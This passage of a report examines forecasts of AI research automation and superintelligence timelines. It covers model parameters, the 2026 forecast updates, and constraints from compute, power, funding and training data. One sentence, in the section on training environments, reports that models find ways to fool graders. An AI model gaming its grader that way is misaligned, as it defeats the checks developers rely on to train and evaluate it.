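where s is the percentage improvement in taste that comes from a one per cent rise in effective compute. Doublings get shorter if s is larger than β. In the median case β is 0.315 and s is 0.248, so b is about 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, the fourth would take more than ten. At the old model's 0.7, it would take about two.

The median case therefore has no taste-only singularity, but 38 per cent of the simulations do, and 17 per cent accelerate at least as sharply as *AI 2027* did. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35 per cent accelerate that sharply, partly because settings that let AI help more with research both bring the coder's arrival forward and speed up later progress.

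With a median b of 1.2, AI can still reach superintelligence after the feedback from taste has weakened, because compute keeps growing in the new model. Growing compute also makes the results less polarised. The old takeoff model held chips fixed, and its runs tended either to explode or to stall for a very long time. The new model has more outcomes in between.

The weak point is s, which depends on how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a typical one does, and on how fast AI climbs from the typical level to the top. The estimate of that speed is based on how long AI took to pass through the human range on various other measures. Research taste might be harder or easier to acquire than those skills, and in December 2025 there was little direct evidence either way. If s were only 27 per cent higher, the median case would be exactly at the threshold.

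Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates fall on either side of this threshold. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's median for the speed of the climb as 3 on the model's scale, 43 per cent higher than Lifland's earlier 2.1. With Lifland's other settings, the median case would then accelerate. Lifland raised his estimate to 2.3 that month after seeing preliminary results from a research-taste test by P-Zero Research. He also raised his estimate of what a top researcher gets from each experiment to 4 times as much as a median researcher, up from 3.7. Together, these changes bring his median closer to the threshold but probably not past it.

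### What the authors adjust by hand

Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the model's output to reach their final forecast, and some of the adjustments account for inputs the model leaves out.

The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks that modeling data properly would delay the automated coder a little, especially if synthetic data proves a poor substitute for real data. In December 2025 he moved his median from late 2030 to the middle of 2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. This judgment-based shift of a year and a half is larger than the one-year shift from adding experiment compute to the equations.

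Accounting for AI's effect on chip production moves the dates earlier instead, but mostly for stages after the automated coder. The model's compute follows a schedule, so it leaves out any compute that AI might add by improving chips or growing the wider economy. Lifland expects this feedback to take longer than software research, but thinks a year might be enough for it to matter. He also expects a company with unlimited AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments. He therefore raised the probability that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years from 43 to 60 per cent, and within one year from 26 to 30 per cent.

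Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August 2026, turned the same judgment into explicit rules. He drew a maximum length for takeoff at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and shortened any simulation that exceeded it. He also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unforeseen steps in research. These rules are crude, but unlike adding "unknown factors" to a median, they show readers how much he thinks the missing inputs matter.

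### The forecasts of 2026

After December 2025 the dates moved earlier again, and this time mostly because of new evidence.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, 2028 | Superhuman coder, 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, late 2029 | Automated coder, 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2028 | Automated coder, mid-2030 | Faster growth of time horizons |
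| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New evidence on coding and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario’s figures with events and found progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that continued, the takeoff in the scenario would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75 per cent. They warned that simply extending the pace would miss a likely slowdown in the growth of training compute and staff. The percentage also averages very different measures, and they found the speed-up from AI much further behind schedule than most of the others.

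AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder forward by about a year and a half, without changing how inputs were treated. METR had revised its set of tasks, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about half a year at a four-month doubling time.

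By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons, because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two alternatives. One relates company revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

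The date in that calculation depends heavily on uplift, which companies still measure badly. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. If they were right and the other inputs stay the same, the date moves to about September 2027. METR's study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had made this too low. Starting from 1.04 puts the date in the spring of 2030.

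The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the settings and each date depends on the same projections of compute and staff. The project acknowledges that it may have favoured familiar answers without meaning to, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings.

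The August version added one constraint, the time needed for retraining, by simulating the leading model's training run. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The dates explicitly assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude delays from a pause, a new law or a long safety review.

### The November 2026 forecast

Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates by much more. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The update calculates that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large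 by November.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
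| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the automation levels that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The last three methods include no feedback from AI to research, so they can give a date in 2027 if recent trends continue for about a year, without self-sustaining acceleration. The inputs behind those trends must still keep growing, and the method that extrapolates labour uplift relies on reports from staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

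The February date needs more caution. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every simulation that failed to match the new measurement, which left a small and unusual minority. This is a sound way to update if the model's equations are right and its settings were too cautious, but if the equations are wrong, the surviving runs contain the same mistake. They investigated why their model had been so far off and came to no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The measurement is uncertain too, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3.

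Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks growth in experiment compute probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the authors are attributing to AI labour some of the acceleration caused by experiment compute, an input they added to their own model a year earlier.

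Davidson (2026) argues more narrowly in *Updates from METR report* that if more AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, experiment compute cannot be as strict a bottleneck as some economists suppose, although it could still become one later. The equal-weight CES formula supports this, because even at ρ = −0.4, the value from manufacturing, the speed of progress doubles once labour has grown about fivefold. A doubling therefore rules out only values of the elasticity of substitution, σ, that are much closer to zero.

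Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from the superhuman AI researcher to AI that can do all white-collar work. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect a longer wait often argue that AI would first need data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the researchers are. METR measured progress inside a company whose work is AI research, so its findings can't settle that argument. The forecast for white-collar work depends much more on the model's assumption that data keeps pace with algorithms than the forecast for the researcher does.

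## Forecasts with slowing compute growth: chips, electricity and money

Even the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely on a schedule of future compute, and in such schedules growth usually slows around the end of the decade. In one forecast, AI progress is proportional to growth in compute, so the slowdown delays some milestones by years. In another, AI still automates 99 per cent of AI research by 2032.

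### Time horizons tied to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what happens to METR's time-horizon trend if companies can't keep adding compute at the recent pace. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve by the usual law of motion, with experiment compute as the only research input. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, then

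growth rate of time horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. As long as ε, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The researchers inferred from history that ε is constant, since time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at fairly steady rates until 2025. As a check, they compared models of different sizes that share algorithms, first within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and then within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. A single value of ε, about 0.45, fitted both families well across a 10,000-fold range of training compute. However, the trend levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

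The main scenario uses OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. In this scenario, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. After 2030, it continues growing at the rate projected for 2029–30.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
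| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that would have come two years after the slowdown began takes six years instead, a delay of four years. One that would have come after three and a half years is delayed by seven. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall with scale, as the levelling-off suggests it might, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

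The model assumes that no amount of research labour, human or AI, can improve algorithms. This rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, so the model can't count as evidence against one. In an appendix that adds human staff, halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent. That calculation gives labour two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third, apparently the reverse of what Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI. Swapping the weights would bring the figure even closer to 50 per cent.

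AI labour is the larger omission. Compute grows about 3.3-fold a year before its growth rate halves. To keep time horizons on trend after that, effective research labour would have to grow about 34-fold a year if labour has a third of the weight, or 5.5-fold if it has two-thirds. AI might supply 5.5-fold growth for several years, but 34-fold growth would be hard to sustain. Both figures would be higher if compute and labour complement each other.

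Recent data also fit the proportional rule less well. In the paper's data, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Time horizons have since doubled roughly every four months, or eightfold a year, while OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Something other than total compute must have contributed, perhaps the move to reinforcement learning or help from AI itself. The constant of proportionality has evidently changed once already, though slower compute growth could still slow the newer trend.

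METR's researchers had expected a milder effect when they introduced the time-horizon trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They wrote that limits on compute would slow the trend "somewhat", but that extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. They also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would let AI complete one-month tasks sooner.

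### Kwa's model of research automation

Thomas Kwa of METR builds that automation into METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. He reduced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. His equation for software efficiency S is

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

where L is human staff, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does 90 per cent of them, each of the others gets ten times as many people. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100 per cent without reaching it.

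| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Software progress in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of research tasks automated by then | 25 to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that raises f from 50 to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α+ζ) | 12 to 35% |
| Combined returns, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β, how quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human staff | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
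| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold in 2030, easing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa gives the median date for 99 per cent automation as late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 later in the text. He calls several of his assumptions conservative. In his model, AI never automates the last tasks. The model also doesn't use time horizons, and it leaves out research taste, which drives much of the later acceleration in the AI Futures Model. But he sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute to 1, which favours faster progress because neither input can then cap it.

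Kwa found that moving labour's share to either end of its range changes the date by only about two months, even though the share determines how much automation helps. Labour and compute both grow so much that shifting weight from one to the other makes little difference. At the midpoints of his ranges, labour per remaining task grows about 1,300-fold by the time AI has automated 99 per cent of the work, and compute grows about 270-fold.

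That result depends on the compute schedule. Kwa gives ranges for five of the eight quantities but only one schedule for compute, which his published sensitivity analysis does not vary. The next table applies his equations to other compute schedules, using the same midpoints.

| Path of compute | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year with no slowdown | Early 2032 |
| Kwa's schedule | August 2032 |
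| 1.6-fold a year from January 2026, half the initial growth rate | End of 2036 |
| Kwa's schedule to the end of 2029, then no growth | About 2045 |

Kwa's slowdown delays the forecast date by only about half a year because it comes late. At these settings, AI already does about 95 per cent of research tasks by the end of 2029. An earlier or deeper slowdown would cause a much longer delay. If compute stopped growing in 2030, labour's share would become one of the most important numbers in the model, and the date would move from about 2051 at the low end of the share's range to about 2041 at the high end.

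A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's note tried a different variation and reached a similar conclusion. Adding bottlenecks between inputs delayed automation by perhaps two years, less than the commenter had expected. The pace of compute growth and the shape of the automation curve seemed "to drive a lot".

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress, or growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and laboratories find neither new architectures nor new ways to spend resources usefully. In his own equations, though, halving compute growth from 2026 is enough to prevent 99 per cent automation before 2036. Whether his schedule is realistic depends on how fast companies can obtain chips, electricity and money.

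### Chips

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimated that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch's October 2026 count found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will settle at the same rate, so the newer figure is the better guide to the next few years. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

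Kwa's rate of 2.6-fold a year is close to this, but it looks low for the leading laboratories, which have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 20 per cent, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. At the newer world rate of 2.5-fold, they would reach that share in three years, around the end of 2028. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. OpenAI's projections and Kwa's schedule both show growth slowing at about this time.

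Chip production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and three companies supply most of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes this memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reports that Micron, one of the three suppliers, has sold its entire output through 2026.

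AI companies can get more of some components by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, the processor part of the chip. Suppliers of memory and packaging therefore have to expand before AI companies can get much more. AI companies could get more logic by taking capacity from phones and computers, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck in the next few years. By March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) had already reported a shortage of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers.

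By a rough calculation, outbidding other chip buyers could help AI companies for just under five years, until about 2030. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so increasing new capacity 2.5-fold a year takes about 1.6 times as many chips each year. At that rate, AI would go from using 12 per cent of advanced logic production to needing all of it by about 2030, or sooner if each chip uses more silicon. New factories would extend the period, but companies would have to start building them now.

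Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each kind of expansion takes. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building an advanced factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are reluctant to commit a trillion dollars before seeing what the last hundred billion earned, so longer lead times slow growth. If OpenAI's spending trend continued, it would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

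Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's forecast started from annual growth of 2.2-fold, and OpenAI then planned to triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Investors evidently didn't wait for returns from one round of spending before funding the next. Physical delays remain, however, and the longest, for building new chip factories, mostly affect growth after 2028.

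AI can help soonest by improving software for existing chips, and later by improving chip designs. Some of these gains don't appear in counts of computation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that over the past year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is higher because it also counts improvements in memory and in communication between chips. These improvements help inference more than experiments, so they could give a laboratory many more automated researchers without a proportional increase in the experiments they can run.

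Factory construction is the step AI is least likely to speed up this decade. Epoch AI suggests that robots might build faster and AI might improve project designs, but calls these possibilities very speculative. Davidson's model and GATE let chip supply respond to AI, but that response takes years of construction unless AI speeds up construction itself.

### Electricity and local opposition

By late 2025, AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Chips are becoming more energy-efficient, but Epoch AI finds that their price per computation is falling at about the same rate. Each dollar spent on chips therefore still adds about as much electricity demand as before.

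OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its demand is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI alone would reach about 75 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI expects two to three for plants that serve AI, because rich customers may be able to remove some of the usual obstacles. Its estimates don't add time for connecting to the grid, which may require new lines and substations, or for training enough workers. Schedules for large data centers vary. The developer Crusoe planned to bring a campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years from planning to completion.

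Much smaller sites can be built faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and the site needed about 300 megawatts after an expansion. Since Colossus opened in 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. Electricity has therefore not yet stopped companies from building larger sites, though this trend covers only the largest site, not how many other projects are waiting for power.

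AI could relieve this constraint quickly by making models do the same work with less electricity. It might also speed up engineering studies and permit applications within a year or two, though there is little evidence yet on how much time that would save. Manufacturing turbines, laying cables and building power plants would take longer to speed up because they depend on workers, factories and eventually robots.

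Opposition from residents can add delays that engineering cannot shorten. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the past three years came to $85 billion.

So far, this opposition has done little to limit compute. The $85 billion in cancelled projects is about an eighth of what the largest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026 alone, and a developer rejected by one town can try another. But moving a project can mean starting again with land, permits and a grid connection. If restrictions spread to whole states, compute growth could slow nationally.

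More capable AI won't make residents agree to construction faster, and it may give them more reasons to object. If it does, permission to build would become scarcer as AI improves, while investment would grow. The compute schedules of Whitfill and colleagues and of Kwa don't include this effect.

### Money

Funding can increase in response to AI much faster than factory output can. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company growing at that rate can rent existing data centres almost immediately. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of its successor.

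Such deals mostly move compute from one user to another. When many companies have money and few chips are available, prices rise, as in 2026, when the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's investment by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and reported that this still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Some of the money pays for leases, power contracts and existing systems, so spending can rise well before usable compute does.

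The next increases will also be harder to finance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or find outside investors. Axios reported that investors were already less interested in OpenAI's shares because it spent so heavily on compute.

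In the long run, AI spending can't keep growing faster than the economy. Epoch AI puts the industry's investment at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Once the leading laboratories can no longer take a larger share of existing chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require investment to more than double annually, even as chips become more cost-effective. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed today's world output by 2034. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility "running out of GDP".

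Kwa's slower schedule has the same problem in a milder form. Chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so doubling annual purchases of compute takes about 50 per cent more money. If a laboratory's share of the world's chips stays constant, compute growth close to twofold a year from 2030 to 2035 requires spending to rise about sevenfold in five years. AI could earn enough to fund this, but Kwa doesn't check whether it would.

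Compute would keep growing after spending reached its financial limit. If annual spending levelled off after a period of 2.5-fold growth, and chips kept improving by 30 per cent a year, the stock of compute would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. If spending then grew by 3 per cent a year with the economy, compute growth would eventually approach 1.34-fold a year. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect an abrupt halt in 2029, because laboratories can keep training new models even on a fixed amount of compute.

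AI can postpone this limit by raising revenue, as it has already done within months for individual companies. To remove the limit, AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster, and businesses would first have to reorganise around AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic feedback out of their main calibration partly because they expect it to be slower than feedback through research. They add that small obstacles to releasing models would also reduce revenue, leaving less money for further compute.

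### Months or decades

The table shows how much compute would grow over different periods at the recent rate of new supply and at the rate a slowly growing economy could support.

| Length of forecast | Growth at 1.34-fold a year | Growth at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3 years | 2.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 10 years | 19-fold | 9,500-fold |

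Over four months, even the faster rate increases the stock by less than half. A forecast of a takeoff that short can hold compute fixed without much error, because a power plant or chip factory ordered on the first day would contribute nothing before the end. Any chips that arrive in that time were ordered earlier. Electricity and money matter little unless a laboratory loses the power supply or funding it already has.

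Treating compute as fixed is less reliable for one laboratory than for the whole world. A laboratory with a fifth of the world's AI compute could in principle increase its supply fivefold, once, by renting or buying everyone else's, if it had enough money and the owners were willing. Because Davidson and Houlden assume fixed compute, they could understate how fast one company would progress in a short takeoff.

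Over ten years, the two rates lead to a 500-fold difference in compute, so a forecaster has to justify choosing one over the other. Power plants and factories can go from plans to full production in that time. AI might also have raised economic growth by then, or local opposition might have blocked construction. A forecaster who holds compute fixed for a decade ignores all of this, while one who extends the recent rate assumes that funding, factory construction and public consent will continue.

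Compute growth before a takeoff also affects how fast the takeoff goes. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified AI Futures Model to simulate a company that loses nine-tenths of its research compute and gets no more. Takeoff takes about six times as long as it would if the company kept all its compute but got no more, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to eight times. The slowdown is less than tenfold partly because the company has more time to find better algorithms before it reaches each level of capability.

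At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's stock of chips increases tenfold in about two and a half years. If a laboratory's share stays constant, a takeoff that begins in early 2028 would have about a tenth of the compute available to one that begins in mid-2030. By the simulation's estimate, the earlier takeoff would be several times slower, even if compute stayed fixed during each.

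## The dispute over training data

Most forecasts of recursive self-improvement have no separate term for data, which amounts to assuming that data keep pace with the other inputs. Critics challenged this assumption in 2025 and 2026. Davidson answered them in September 2026 in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*. He concedes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion, but argues that progress would still accelerate.

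A company can lack data in three ways. It may need more of what it already has, such as coding exercises of the same difficulty. It may need better data that show the same skills at a higher level, such as an expert's solutions instead of a student's. Or it may have no data that show a particular skill. A collection of finished spreadsheets, for example, doesn't show how an analyst built them.

Depending on when it occurs, a shortage of training data could delay the automation of AI research, slow the software explosion that might follow, or keep AI from learning to do the rest of the economy's work.

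### Data for automating AI research

AI companies first train a model on an enormous body of text and then train it on tasks, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. The tasks take place in training environments, such as a folder of code with a bug in it or a working copy of a shopping website.

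Programming suits this approach because the code is the work itself, and a computer can test it. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that for most other work the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He also guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making the data used to train AI to code.

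In the Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says that a shortage of data will slow the automation of AI research. Coding is only part of that research. Researchers also design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of what they know is tacit, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed considers what would happen if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job. He expects that training could begin only after months of recording, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this kind of data would take even longer. He thinks such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years.

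That figure is a guess, and a chip factory is a poor test case for an intelligence explosion that needs no new chips. AI companies have direct access to their own research, so they can see where AI fails at it and build training tasks for those weaknesses. Even so, Forethought largely agrees with Reed about this phase. Demonstrations of research taste are scarce, and skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks. If that continues, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the research process, which could cause a significant delay.

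People who build environments disagree about what holds them back. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that the main shortage is of experts. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and few good ones are available to hire. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment start-ups and AI companies for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. One founder told them that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Models find ways to fool the grader, so a reliable task takes many revisions.

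The tasks also become less useful as the model improves, so developers need harder ones. If a model always fails or always succeeds at a task, its scores give no information about which approach works better. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached around 70 per cent.

### What companies pay for data

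Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and a detailed copy of a product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion.

Expert time is expensive, with a top rate of $400 an hour in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In China, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a person using an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Buyers have begun to compare models trained with and without the purchased data, and they drop suppliers whose data are messy. The six largest Chinese laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according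 to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

These sums buy far less human work than the ten billion hours in Reed's thought experiment. Mercor recruits professionals to write tasks and grade answers. Its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build sample financial models. At that rate, Mercor's payments to contractors would buy about nine million hours a year, less than a thousandth of ten billion.

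Better learning methods might make up for a shortage of training data. Forethought notes that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would close only part of that gap, but it would offset a thousandfold shortage of data. Reed replies that greater efficiency doesn't help where the relevant data don't exist.

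Companies spend many times more on compute than on data, so they could afford to buy much more data. Perhaps they don't because extra data would help little, or because good data are hard to get quickly at any price. McIntyre's warning that rushed environments turn out to be "slop" favours the second explanation, as does the fact that some buyers reject what they have paid for. Purchases also understate total spending on data, because companies generate some data themselves. Transformer cites guesses that this takes around 20 per cent of their compute.

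### How much past progress came from data

Beren Millidge made a broader criticism in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually credit algorithms with any progress that increases in compute don't explain. Millidge argues that most of this remainder came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

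Millidge relied on experience in the field and said he had no detailed evidence. He proposed a direct test in which a 2022 design and a 2025 design are each trained on data from both years separately, with the same compute, and the four results are compared.

Epoch AI finds Millidge's argument partly convincing, especially the part about synthetic data and distillation. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But somebody has to train the teacher first, so distillation helps companies that are catching up more than it helps the leader. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found rapid progress.

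The claim can be true even if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most efficiency gains came from a few algorithms that work better at large scale. They measured how well models predict text, and data chosen to teach mathematics or coding could greatly improve those skills without much effect on that measure.

If Millidge is right, an explosion could be more likely or less likely. Epoch AI suggests that gains from data may depend less on growing training runs, so better training environments alone might be enough for an explosion. But forecasters usually estimate r, the returns to software research, by counting researchers or their spending as the effort behind past progress. If some of that progress came from outside experts they didn't count, and the number of those experts grew faster than the number of researchers, their estimates of r are too high.

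Whether training data limits recursive self-improvement depends largely on whether AI can take over the work of selecting and creating it. Choosing which web pages to keep looks easy to automate, because AI can train small models on different selections and compare them, but the supply of web pages is limited. Creating tasks that teach a model a new skill is harder to automate, and Millidge expects advanced AI later partly because this work still needs so much expert labour.

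### Data during a software explosion

Forethought dismisses the worry about data quantity. It argues that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. The first argument overlooks that the usual measures of software progress count only compute. Chinchilla scaling, for instance, saved compute by training smaller models on more text. Forethought gives a better argument in its footnotes. Processing data takes computation, so a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep multiplying its training data even if the supply were unlimited.

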